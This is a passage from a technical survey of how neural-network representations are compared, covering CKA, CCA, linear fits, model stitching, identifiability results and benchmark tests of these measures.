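Replacing T with a small nonlinear network would fix this example, but the result would then depend on the network's allowed size. As the map becomes more flexible, the comparison gets closer to testing only whether Y determines X, which is true of almost any layer that keeps its inputs distinct.

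### A feature can be present and unused

D depends only on the activations of one layer, not on how later layers use them. Suppose the layer outputs (s1, s2) in both snapshots, but the weights of the next layer change from (3, 1) to (3, 0). D is zero and a probe still recovers s2 perfectly, but s2 no longer affects the output. Finding out whether a network uses a feature requires an intervention, such as holding the feature constant and checking whether the output changes.

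A linear map can fit well between two networks that compute different functions. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, some solutions have hidden layers that are not tailored to the task. Linear fits from those layers to the activations of networks that computed a different function had a high R². The fit from a tailored layer to an untailored one was poor even when both networks computed the same function.

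Model stitching includes the output in the comparison. It uses a simple fitted map to join the frozen early layers of one network (the sender) to the frozen late layers of another (the receiver). If the combination is about as accurate as the receiver on its own, the two networks count as compatible at that layer. In continual learning, the new snapshot could be the sender and the old one the receiver. An old network that used only s1 would then work perfectly with a new snapshot that had lost s2, although D is 1. Stitching shows whether the receiver's late layers can use the sender's features, but not whether the sender's own late layers do.

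The result depends on what the map is trained to match. Matching the receiver's activations at the joint is closest to D. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that this can be too strict, because it ignores which directions matter to the later layers. Training the map on the correct labels or the receiver's outputs can be too forgiving, because the map may exploit irregularities in the later layers to reach the right answer. As a compromise, the paper matches the receiver's activations at every layer from the joint to the last hidden layer.

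*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, which compares tables of similarities between inputs, as CKA does. High kernel alignment can therefore guarantee low error after stitching, though the guarantee in the other direction is much weaker.

### Stitching noise into a digit classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together two networks trained on different tasks. The receiver had learned to recognize handwritten digits on randomly colored backgrounds, and the sender had learned to name the background color and ignore the digit. They trained the map between the networks on images in which each digit always had the same background color. At all five points where they joined the networks, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone.

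The sender might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues repeated the test with plain patches of color and a receiver trained on gray digits. The receiver classified 99.0% of digits correctly on its own, and the stitched network classified 100% of the color patches correctly. They then replaced the sender's activations with random noise grouped into ten clusters, one for each class, and this worked equally well.

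The likely explanation is that a linear map can easily move ten clusters. If their centers are linearly independent, it can send them to any ten positions, including those that correspond to the ten digits in the receiver. The map then works like the earlier lookup table, but with one entry per class instead of one per input. Testing on held-out images doesn't reveal this, because a new image lands close to the center of its class.

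D is less prone to this problem because the activations in X also vary within each class, and T has to reconstruct that variation too. But if a layer represents little besides the class, D can be misleadingly small for the same reason. Fitting and scoring the map within a single class is a simple way to check for this.

Smith and colleagues also stitched an ImageNet classifier to a network that recognises birdsong. They think a failed stitch is no more conclusive than a successful one, because the fitting may have missed a good map. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues in response that standard stitching goes wrong because it ignores the invariances of the two networks, and proposes a version that accounts for them. In the example with digits, the color network gives the same answer when the digit changes, and the shape network gives the same answer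 when the color changes. A map trained on images where color and digit always go together can't reveal that difference.

### Finding out which feature changed

We can use the residuals xᵢ − T yᵢ to identify what the later network has lost, which we can't do from a value such as D = 1 alone. In the "lost" case the residuals are (0, s2), so they lie along the second neuron, and their sign depends on whether the shape is round or square. With real data, we can run principal component analysis on the residuals or look at the inputs with the largest residuals.

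The least-squares map is better for this than the map that defines D. In the example with one odd input among 1,000, the least-squares residuals identify the odd input, while the map that defines D spreads the error evenly over all the inputs. The residuals from either map show only what Y lacks, so seeing what the later network has gained requires fitting the map in the other direction.

In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) look for groups of inputs that one network treats as similar and the other doesn't. For each input, the method ranks all the others by distance in each representation. It then compares the two ranks of every pair, giving more weight to pairs that are close in at least one representation. Clustering these differences produces small grids of images for a person to inspect. In the "lost" case, a grid might show red round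 shapes next to red square ones because the later network no longer tells them apart. A viewer could then see that form is the missing feature.

The method uses distances, so harmless stretching would also count as a difference. The paper therefore includes an optional first step that fits a linear map to maximize the CKA between the two representations.

In one test, two networks learned from upright and upside-down digits. One had to give both versions of a digit the same label, and the other had to give them different labels. The grids showed that the first network mixed upright and upside-down 6s, 7s and 9s. In another test, Kondapaneni and colleagues represented each bird photo as 112 scores for concepts such as wing pattern, then deleted the score for spotted wings. The grids for the reduced representation mixed birds with and without spotted wings. Grids from a standard dictionary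 method looked the same for the full and reduced representations and were unrelated to wings.

They also compared two image models, DINO and DINOv2, without knowing in advance how the models differed. Only DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and for gibbons with white fur on the chin.

The method also scored higher than sparse autoencoders and other baselines, but the score is the share of image pairs in a grid that are closer in one representation than in the other, which is nearly what the method searches for. Kondapaneni and colleagues treat the score as a proxy and recommend looking at the grids too. They add that two equally good alignments can lead to different explanations. They also report that only some of the differences they found in photos of maple trees matched differences in classification.

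### When networks must agree up to a linear map

So far nothing has required two networks to be linearly related at all. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that in one setting they have to be. They consider models that choose among a set of outputs, such as classes or next words, with probabilities

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)), summed over all outputs y′.

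Here f(x) is the vector of M activations in the last hidden layer, and g(y) is the vector of weights for output y. Many image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities for every input. For any two outputs a and b, the logarithm of p(a | x)/p(b | x) is f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)), because the denominators cancel. Both models must therefore satisfy

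f′(x) · (g′(a) − g′(b)) = f(x) · (g(a) − g(b)).

If the differences between the weight vectors for M such pairs of outputs form the columns of matrices L and L′, then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). When both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). Each representation is then an invertible linear image of the other, so D is zero in both directions.

The matrices can be invertible only if there are at least M + 1 outputs. The theorem fails with fewer. For example, suppose a two-class classifier has last layer (s1, s2) but its output depends only on s1. We can replace s2 with s1·s2 without changing any probability, but D between the two versions is 1. GPT-2 meets the condition, with about 50,000 possible tokens and vectors on the order of a thousand entries. The tasks of Kim and colleagues have far fewer classes than their residual network has activations per layer, so the theorem gives no reason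 to expect a linear relation for these networks.

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are exactly equal, and it covers only the last hidden layer. In practice, Roeder and colleagues found approximate agreement. When they trained a word-prediction model twice with two-dimensional representations, a single linear map brought one model's points almost onto the other's. The agreement improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

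### Nearly equal outputs

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that the conclusion can fail completely if the probabilities are only almost equal. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same.

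In the two-dimensional version of their construction, the classes are directions around a circle, and each input's vector points roughly towards its own class. A second model has the same classes in a different order. If the output weights are long, both models give nearly all the probability to the correct class, so their outputs are almost the same. But for some reorderings, no linear map comes close to turning one arrangement into the other. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the weights from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed around 0.001.

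This doesn't contradict the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, whose proof uses the logarithms of all the probabilities, including tiny ones. The two models differ greatly on which wrong answer is most likely, but the KL divergence weights each output by its probability, so this difference barely affects it.

Nielsen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in CIFAR-10 networks with only two neurons in the last layer. In one network the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in a retrained copy it lay between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

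The experiment shows that equally good networks can have different representations, but these two networks didn't have nearly equal outputs. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, almost as large as the test loss, so the experiment doesn't show that networks with nearly equal outputs can differ in this way. Using only two neurons also makes the effect more likely, because in a layer with ten or more neurons, the centers of ten clusters can be linearly independent, and then a linear map can put them in any order.

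As a remedy, the paper proposes the log-likelihood variance distance between the outputs of two models. For each output, it rescales each model's log-probability by how much it varies, then measures how much the difference between the two models varies across inputs. It repeats this with inputs and outputs exchanged, and the distance is essentially the largest of these values. An unlikely output can therefore affect the distance as much as a likely one.

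If this distance is at most ε, a covariance-based measure of the dissimilarity between the representations, which is different from D, is at most 2Mε. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two neurons and about 0.0007 for a layer of 768. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to be informative. On small synthetic tasks, however, both the distance and the dissimilarity fell as the networks became wider, even where the bound was uninformative.

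Networks may also have similar representations for reasons other than having the same outputs. Braun and colleagues found that linear networks are more robust to noise in their weights when their hidden layers are tailored to the task, and they suggest that this robustness explains why trained networks often resemble each other.

### Carrying features between language models

If two language models are close to linearly related, we should be able to move a feature from one to the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this with pairs of a small and a large model from the same family. They fitted affine maps (linear maps with an intercept) in both directions between the models' residual streams, the running vectors that each layer reads and adds to. They did this by minimising squared error plus a penalty that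 encouraged each map to undo the other.

They first tested the maps by stitching. The table gives the loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better.

| Model pair | Small model | Large model | Small start, large finish | Large start, small finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

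Chen and colleagues' description of the stitched models as close to the originals is fair for GPT-2, but for Pythia and Gemma, joining the small model's early layers to the large model's later layers gives clearly worse results than the small model alone. Mapping the small model's activations into the large model's space and back raised its loss by less than 1%, compared with 1.4% to 13% for the large models in the opposite direction, where the map into the narrower layer has to discard some directions of the activation space.

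Linear probes transferred best. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M, mapped Pythia 160M's activations into the smaller model's activation space, and applied the probes without retraining. Across eight classification datasets, the transferred probes were on average about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia 160M.

Steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behavior, transferred with mixed results. The test was whether a vector could make Gemma answer in a given language without being asked to. A transferred vector's success rate, divided by that of a vector computed in the target model, was close to 1 for some languages and close to 0 for others. Vectors for more frequent languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

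Sparse autoencoders lost the most, leaving between 21% and 42% of the variance unexplained when moved from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one. They couldn't have captured all of it, because the smaller model's features span at most as many directions as that model has neurons. They were still useful as a starting point for further training, and for Pythia they cut the computation needed to reach a good fit by 30% to 50%.

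In GPT-2, features that respond to the structure of a sentence, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that respond to meaning tended to transfer very well or badly. One feature switched off an attention head (a component that moves information between words) in the small model. In the larger model it also switched off a head, but it switched another one on as well. Chen and colleagues have no explanation for this. The models in each of their pairs share a tokenizer and training data, so models from different families may well be harder to connect.

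## Which measures give the right answer when it is known?

By 2019, researchers had conflicting answers to whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), Wang and colleagues looked for the largest groups of neurons in two networks such that every neuron in either group was, within a set tolerance, a weighted sum of neurons in the other. These groups were very small in intermediate layers, which suggests that the networks have little in common. Kornblith and colleagues used linear CKA and found that corresponding layers were very similar.

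The more permissive maps found less agreement because the two methods count different things as a match. Suppose two layers have ten neurons each, and every neuron outputs s1 plus its own noise, half as large as s1. With many inputs, linear CKA between the layers is 0.95, because all the neurons share s1 and the noise is spread over many directions with little variance. But no linear map from the other layer can predict a neuron's own noise, which makes up 45% of the length of its activation vector. If the tolerance is lower than that, no neuron has a match and the groups are empty. Linear-fit R² is 0.78. Each of these results is correct under its own definition of similarity, so none of them can be treated as the true similarity.

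Since there is no true score to compare with, researchers test measures indirectly. They can build networks so that they know which pairs should score higher than others, or they can check whether the score follows differences in behaviour, such as accuracy. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) calls the first approach grounding by design and the second grounding by prediction.

### Finding the same layer in another network

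Kornblith and colleagues ran an early layer-matching test in which the right answer was known by design. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer of another and checked whether it was at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so guessing among the other nine would be right about 11% of the time.

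They repeated the test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, reading the activations at four points in each of the encoder's twelve sublayers. The table gives the share of correct matches. For the Transformers, it gives the range over the four points.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85–95% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 88–95% |
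| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 76–90% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% | 85–91% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87–96% |
| Linear regression (R²) | 45.4% | 37–84% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 74–96% |

On the convolutional networks, CCA and its variants did little or no better than guessing, and changing SVCCA's threshold didn't help. Having too few inputs for the number of activations may explain much of this. The first layer produces 16,384 activations per image and the pooling layer only 64. If one flattens each layer's activations into a vector and uses the 50,000 training images, any layer has a mean squared CCA of about 0.33 with the first layer of another network by chance. Between two narrow layers, the chance level is close to zero, so a wide layer can score as the best match regardless of what it represents.

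The Transformer results fit this explanation. All the sublayers have the same width, and the test used 75,804 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than the number of neurons in a sublayer. Mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. CKA's 99.3% is impressive, but it doesn't establish a general ranking of the measures.

Linear regression is the measure in this test most similar to D, and it can fail the test without being wrong about shared information. Suppose layer 5 of one network outputs (s1, s2). In the other network, layer 4 outputs (10·s1, s2), and layer 5 outputs (s1, s2) with a little noise. Linear regression fits perfectly from layer 4 and almost perfectly from layer 5, so it picks layer 4. The test counts this as an error, although a linear readout can recover both features from layer 4. D would also pick layer 4. Linear CKA picks layer 5 because its score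 for layer 4 is only 0.71.

### Probe accuracy as the standard

Two years later, Ding and colleagues proposed that a measure should both respond to changes that affect how well a probe performs (sensitivity) and stay stable under changes that don't, such as a new random seed (specificity).

The first specificity check compared pairs of BERT models pretrained from different seeds. Under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. Under linear CKA, layers of the same model had to be three layers apart before the distance between them exceeded the distance between seeds. Under Procrustes distance, they had to be four or five layers apart.

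To check sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two seeds. Meanwhile they tracked the accuracy of a probe that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, which started at 80% (chance is 50%).

| Measure | Components deleted before the change stands out | Probe accuracy by then |
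|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

So the measure least affected by the seed was also the worst at detecting a loss. To get a fairer comparison, Ding and colleagues collected sets of representations that varied in several ways. They took the most accurate representation in each set as the reference, then calculated the rank correlation between the others' distances from it and their differences from it in accuracy. The table shows the results for language models.

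| What varies | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | matching questions to answers (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
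| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Ding and colleagues favoured Procrustes distance because it always scored close to the best measure. But the three measures' averages over the language tests are close (0.58, 0.56 and 0.54), and CKA and projection-weighted CCA each did best on tests that suited their invariances. For image classifiers, Procrustes and CKA performed about equally, and neither could predict how well a network would handle corrupted images. Projection-weighted CCA was left out of the image tests because the layers had more neurons than there were images.

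The 100 models in the fourth row started from the same pretrained BERT and did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on the misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The measures' response to random seeds, which looked like a lack of specificity in the first test, therefore partly reflects real differences in behaviour.

Ding and colleagues didn't test linear regression. Projection-weighted CCA is the most similar of the measures they did test, so regression may have similar trouble with seeds. It may not be as good at detecting deleted components, because deleting many small ones barely lowers R².

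### Six tests and 24 measures

ReSi uses both kinds of grounding and covers 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its tests compare the similarity score for a pair of networks with differences in their behaviour. One uses the difference in their accuracy, and the other uses the difference in their individual predictions. The networks in these tests differ only in their seeds.

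For three more tests, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of networks under different conditions. One test varies how many training labels are random. Another varies how reliably a planted shortcut in the input predicts the label, and the third varies how much the training data are augmented with altered copies of the inputs. In each of these tests, two networks from the same group should score higher than two from different groups. The sixth test requires neighbouring layers of one network to score higher than distant ones.

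The table compares linear regression (first number in each cell) with linear CKA (second) on one example network per domain. The accuracy, prediction and layer rows give rank correlations. The other rows give the area under a precision–recall curve, which is 1 when the scores separate the groups perfectly.

| Test | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Text (BERT) | Images (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.17 / 0.27 | −0.38 / −0.06 | 0.19 / 0.36 |
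| Prediction difference | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.02 / 0.48 | 0.21 / 0.30 |
| Random labels | 0.45 / 0.66 | 0.40 / 0.59 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.46 / 0.38 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.90 |
| Layer order | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.87 |

Linear regression beats CKA in only four of the 18 comparisons. On images, it separates the three kinds of training groups almost as well as CKA, or slightly better. Its worst results are on text, where it gives higher similarity scores to pairs of networks that differ more in accuracy.

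The text results may reflect sample size more than they reflect linear maps. BERT's last layer has 768 neurons, and the validation set of film reviews contains only 872 sentences. ReSi calculates R² on the same inputs it uses for the fit, so two unrelated layers would score about 0.88, which leaves very little room for real differences to show.

Other measures that can use every direction of a layer, however small, have the same problem on the accuracy test. Projection-weighted CCA scores −0.33 there, and GULP without a penalty scores −0.36. SVCCA, which discards small directions first, correlates at 0.47 with the prediction differences, about the same as CKA. Scoring linear regression on held-out data would show whether the shortage of sentences causes this problem.

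The accuracy row is also weak evidence for any measure. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten networks per dataset for this test, and the resulting 45 pairs per dataset aren't independent because they share networks.

No measure led in all three domains. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first on text, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. The best measure on images was the overlap between sets of nearest neighbours, which few earlier studies had used. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a measure for the task at hand. They also acknowledge that grounding by design is limited because training conditions don't fully determine what a network learns.

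### Telling families of networks apart

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested whether similarity scores can sort networks by architecture and by whether their training used labels. They divided 35 image models trained on ImageNet into six such families, ranging from ordinary convolutional networks to Transformers trained without labels.

Their measure of success is d′, which subtracts the average similarity between families from the average similarity within a family and divides the result by the typical spread of the scores. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with more measures. One is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which makes a table for each network of how dissimilar each pair of inputs is, then correlates the two tables. Linear predictivity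 fits a linear map and averages the correlation between each neuron's predicted and actual activations.

| Measure | d′ in the 2026 study |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the methods that fit a map directly, separation falls as the maps become more flexible, from matching neurons to rotations to any linear map. The earlier study found the same order, with a separation of 2.02 for linear predictivity. It also reported how often a random pair from one family scores higher than a random pair from different families. This was 93% for RSA and 81% for linear predictivity, where guessing would give 50%. Linear predictivity therefore distinguishes families better than chance, but less well than the other measures in that study.

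Whether this is a defect depends on what the families share. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its criterion rests on human intuition, because networks from different families may converge on similar representations. The 2026 paper leaves open whether linearly readable information is more uniform across families. Theory gives some reason to expect uniformity. Roeder and colleagues proved that classifiers that give the same probabilities must have linearly related last hidden layers, provided there are more classes than neurons in that layer. The supervised models here all distinguish the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. To the extent that their outputs agree, a linear measure should therefore find those with fewer than 1,000 neurons in that layer similar, whatever their architecture.

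The same study also applied the test to brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 images. It checked whether, under each measure, a region in one person resembled the same region in another person more than other regions. The pattern was similar, with RSA, CKA and soft matching doing better than the more flexible maps. RSA and CKA also most closely reproduced the known order of regions along the visual pathway.

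This part is less convincing evidence against linear maps. Wu and colleagues excluded the two CCA measures because the large number of voxels (measurement points) relative to images inflated the scores. They kept linear predictivity and used five-fold cross-validation, which prevents inflated scores. But each map is still fitted to 800 images, and estimation error could blur the differences between regions.

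Wu and colleagues also combined all the measures into one. For each measure, they linked every model to its nearest neighbours, then repeatedly adjusted each network of links towards the average of the others. The combined score reached a d′ of 12.42 for the models, about three times the best value for a single measure, and 21.45 for the brain regions. The measures probably complement one another to some extent, but passing similarity along links between neighbours sharpens clusters by itself, and the study's baseline, simple averaging, does not include this step. Applying the same procedure to RSA alone would show how much of the gain comes from combining measures.

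The clusters from the combined score don't quite match the six families either. Self-supervised models grouped together across architectures, so convolutional networks trained without labels were closer to Transformers trained without labels than to supervised convolutional networks. If that grouping is right, the test was partly wrong to assume that the six families are the correct clusters.

### Moving CKA without changing the network

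CKA does well in many of these tests, but it can change while a network's behaviour stays the same. For example, the channel rescaling in the translation Transformers affects CKA, even though the weights that follow could compensate for it. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear CKA matched 78.6% of layers correctly before rescaling and 95.6% after it, in the same networks.

Yamins and Nayebi constructed pairs of layers in which duplicate neurons push CKA arbitrarily close to zero, even though both networks compute the same function. Changing a few activations can have a similar effect. Suppose 400 inputs are split evenly among the four corners of the square (s1, s2), and the network's output depends only on s1. Adding 30 to the second neuron's activation on four inputs, one from each corner, leaves the output unchanged on all 400 inputs but lowers linear CKA between the old layer and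 the new one from 1 to 0.14. The second neuron's variance rises from 1 to 9.9, and most of that comes from the four changed inputs.

D rises from 0 to 1, as it would if s2 had disappeared, although a probe for s2 on the new layer still classifies 398 of the 400 inputs correctly. Linear-fit R² falls to 0.55. A few extreme activations can distort any measure that relies on squared or maximum errors, so it makes sense to look for them before interpreting a low similarity.

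Davari and colleagues argued in a 2022 workshop paper that CKA is an inadequate measure of similarity in deep learning. The example above suggests that the problem extends beyond CKA.

### A test rewards the invariances it assumes

The layer-matching test treats a difference in scale between layers as real, which favours CKA over linear regression. The test that deletes small components and checks a probe favours linear regression over CKA, because the probe can amplify whatever is left. The test with model families assumes that architecture and training affect the representation, and it penalises any measure that doesn't detect the effect. The score alone doesn't show whether a measure failed such a test because it is noisy or because it correctly ignores something that its user also wants to ignore.

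None of these benchmarks includes D or any other measure based on the worst input, though the 24 measures in ReSi include linear regression. The results for linear predictivity apply to D only in part. D allows the same maps, so it should also be poor at separating families that share their linearly readable features. But the effect of its dependence on the worst input is untested, and the example with four altered activations gives reason to expect noisier rankings.

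A suitable benchmark for D would contain pairs of feature spaces in which a feature has vanished and pairs in which it has only changed scale. Both could be made from a trained network, by deleting a direction that a probe needs or by rescaling it and compensating in the next layer. D separates the "lost" and "stretched" cases clearly, while CKA barely does. This benchmark would favour D, just as layer matching favours CKA, but it would still test whether D keeps its advantage with real activations, held-out inputs and features of different sizes.

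The table below matches research questions to measures, based on these tests and on what each measure ignores.

| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Can the network still do a particular old task? | Fresh linear probe | Needs labels and covers only that task |
| Can a linear readout still recover the old features? | Linear-fit R² from the new layer to the old one, on held-out inputs | Gives little weight to small features |
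| Does the recovery work for every input? | D on held-out inputs, divided by the size of X | One unusual input can determine the value |
| Has a layer lost directions with little variance? | Projection-weighted CCA or Procrustes distance | Random seeds also affect the score |
| Do two networks arrange their inputs in the same way? | Linear CKA, RSA or Procrustes distance | Harmless rescaling lowers the similarity |
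| Which layer of one network corresponds to a layer of another? | Linear CKA, or CCA if inputs far outnumber neurons | Several layers may hold the same features |
| Did two networks have similar architecture and training? | RSA, linear CKA or soft matching | Different families may converge |
| Do individual neurons do the same jobs? | Soft matching | Rotation lowers the score even if no information is lost |
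| Do two networks make the same predictions? | Direct comparison of their outputs | Doesn't cover the hidden layers |
| Does the network use a feature? | Changing the feature and observing the output | Requires finding the feature first |
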